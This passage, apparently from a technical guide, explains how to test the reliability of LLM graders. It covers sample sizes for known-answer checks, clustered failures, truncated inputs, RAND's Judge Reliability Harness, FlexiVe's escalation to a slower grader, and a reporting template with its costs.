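So the team needs 299 checks to find a failure that affects 1% of items, 59 for one that affects 5%, and 2,995 for one that affects 0.1%. If all 299 checks are clean, the grader may still fail on some items, but a failure rate of 1% or more would probably have shown up.

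The calculation assumes that each check is drawn independently and at random from the grader's real workload. Failures caused by limits tend to cluster, so a set of checks can easily miss them. For example, a grader might fail only on transcripts longer than 500,000 tokens, and fail on all of those. If they make up 1% of the workload, a random sample of 299 transcripts will probably include one, but a set of 299 short transcripts won't. The checks therefore need the same spread of lengths as the real work, which a team can get by padding short cases with harmless sessions, as Martin and Roger did.

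Variants of the same item are a weak substitute for new items. If a team makes 300 checks by producing ten versions of each of 30 transcripts, and the grader's failure depends on the underlying transcript, the team has only 30 independent chances to see it. For a failure that occurs 1% of the time, the probability of seeing it at least once drops from 95% to 26%. Failures can also cluster in time, so a team that runs all its checks when load is low may miss timeouts that occur when load is high.

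Repeating a check adds even less. Yang and colleagues had small judges vote several times on the same items and found error correlations of up to 0.97, where 1 means the votes always fail together. Using five votes instead of one raised the smallest judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Some of the checks should include an unfinished answer. DeShong and colleagues compared scores for 35 truncated answers about dental hygiene with scores for 365 others. Qwen3.8-27B scored the truncated answers much lower on relevance (0.607 against 0.990). Granite-4.2-30B's correctness scores hardly differed between the two groups, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored the truncated answers slightly higher on completeness (0.807 against 0.781). All 35 came from one model, so other features of that model's answers may have affected the comparison. A team can avoid this problem by cutting a finished answer short and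 comparing the scores of the two versions.

### What the Judge Reliability Harness tests

RAND, a research organization, publishes an open-source tool that generates checks of this kind. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool has a language model alter existing items, then compares the judge's verdict with the one it should give. The tool can also edit agfents' transcripts saved by Inspect so that they break a rule, and a person can accept, correct or reject each edit.

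RAND's *Reliability Tests* doesn't cover truncated input, token limits, reasoning budgets or timeouts. The tool can reverse an answer's meaning, paraphrase it, change its spacing, lengthen or shorten it, or submit it repeatedly. The shortening test keeps all the key information, so it measures a preference for length rather than the effect of truncation. The transcript test comes closest to testing for truncation and compute limits, and a team could extend it by planting violations at different positions in much longer transcripts.

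Dev and colleagues tried the tool on four judges and four benchmarks and found no judge that was reliable on all of them. On 16 transcripts edited to break a rule, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the right verdict on 11, and three other judges each gave it on 14. Most other tests used about ten items to limit cost. A ten-item test can catch a judge that fails half the time, but it has less than a 10% chance of catching a failure that affects 1% of items.

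### Sending doubtful cases to a slower grader

Once a team can recognize doubtful verdicts, it can use more computation on those alone. *Solve-Detect-Verify* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents FlexiVe, a grader that does this for math solutions. FlexiVe looks for the first wrong step and has a fast mode, which skips most of the reasoning, and a slow mode, which reasons at length.

FlexiVe first runs the fast mode k times and measures how far the runs agree:

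```
agreement = number of runs giving the most common answer / k
```

If agreement among the k runs reaches a threshold, FlexiVe accepts the common answer. Otherwise, it runs the slow mode k/8 times, or once if k is less than 8, and uses that result. Suppose k is 8 and the threshold is 0.8. If six of the eight runs name step 4 as the first error, agreement is only 0.75, so FlexiVe runs the slow mode once.

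These are the results on MATH, a set of competition problems. The F1 scores measure how well each setup found the first error.

| Setup | F1 | Tokens for the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 fast runs | 57.2% | 1.5 million |
| 128 fast runs | 65.0% | 96.8 million |
| 2 slow runs | 81.9% | 5.2 million |
| 4 slow runs | 86.4% | 10.4 million |
| FlexiVe, starting with 32 fast runs | 83.3% | – |
| FlexiVe, starting with 128 fast runs | 85.0% | – |

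Increasing the number of fast runs from 2 to 128 added less than 8 points, which suggests that the runs mostly made the same mistakes. When the runs make the same mistake, FlexiVe accepts it because they agree.

FlexiVe may not save tokens either. A slow run on MATH used about 3.4 times as many tokens as a fast one, so eight fast runs use more tokens than two slow runs, even before any escalation. In the separate test of the fast mode, 32 runs used 24.2 million tokens, more than twice as many as four slow runs, which scored higher. The fast runs can happen at the same time, so FlexiVe can still shorten the wait. To save tokens overall, the first check has to use far fewer than the second, like the single-token check in Claude Code's monitor.

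For failures caused by limits, the stored record is a better trigger for escalation than agreement. The software can escalate any item with a large cut, missing codes, an unfinished reply or an "insufficient evidence" verdict. It can detect large cuts before grading begins and send those items straight to the slower grader, much as the router in *Reasoning Is Not Free* chooses a mode in advance. The slower grader must receive the full evidence.

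None of these triggers will catch a well-formed verdict that is wrong. To look for these errors, the team can send a small random sample of the verdicts that set off no trigger to the slower grader and count how many it changes.

The slower grader also makes mistakes. When Pavlíček and colleagues let their quotation-based system replace a judge's verdicts, it corrected more verdicts than it spoiled, but it overturned 4 to 5 of every 100 correct ones. The gain was largest where the two stages made different errors, and using a model from another company didn't guarantee that. The 27B Qwen judge's errors overlapped more with those of Google's Gemma 4 31B than with those of a smaller Qwen model. A team should compare its two graders' errors on known-answer checks before pairing them.

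### A reporting template and its cost

Yang and colleagues recommend that every report based on a model judge state how many verdicts were readable and the rule for handling unreadable ones. The template below adds the results of the other steps. Its entries describe an invented evaluation of 1,000 transcripts averaging 60,000 tokens.

| What to report | Example entry | Extra grading calls |
|---|---|---|
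| Grader and limits | Model and prompt versions; 64,000 tokens in, 4,000 out, 120 seconds | 0 |
| Coverage | 968 of 1,000; 18 replies cut off, 9 timeouts, 5 with missing codes | 0 |
| Score and worst-case range | 71.3% of graded items passed; range 69.0% to 72.2% | 0 |
| Cuts | 74 transcripts shortened, by 11% on average, all with markers | 0 |
| Parser and retries | Complete JSON only, no default grade; 14 retries, all after network faults | 14 |
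| Use of "insufficient evidence" | 71 of 100 items with the decisive passage removed, 6 of 100 intact ones | 200 |
| Two budgets | Of 100 verdicts, 11 changed at four times the budget and 4 at the same budget | 200 |
| Known-answer checks | Missed 2 of 299 planted faults, flagged 5 of 299 clean versions | 598 |
| Escalation | Slower grader changed 19 of 60 doubtful verdicts and 1 of 20 random ones | 80 |

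The extra calls total 1,092, slightly more than the evaluation itself requires. Dev and colleagues list Claude Sonnet 4.5 at $3 per million input tokens. At that price, reading the transcripts costs $180 for the evaluation and about $197 for the extra calls. These figures exclude the cost of replies and the added cost of using a more expensive model as the second grader.

Most of this is a one-time expense. The removed-evidence and known-answer tests account for 798 of the calls, and a team can reuse their results until it changes the model, the prompt or a limit, or starts grading a different kind of work. Each later evaluation would need about 294 extra calls, or $53. The first four rows need no extra calls, so even a team with no budget for testing can report them.

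People's time may cost more than the tokens. At Fox and colleagues' success rate, a team would have to attempt about 178 removals to get 100 usable items. In Dev and colleagues' tests, a person had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts that a model had edited so that they would break a rule.
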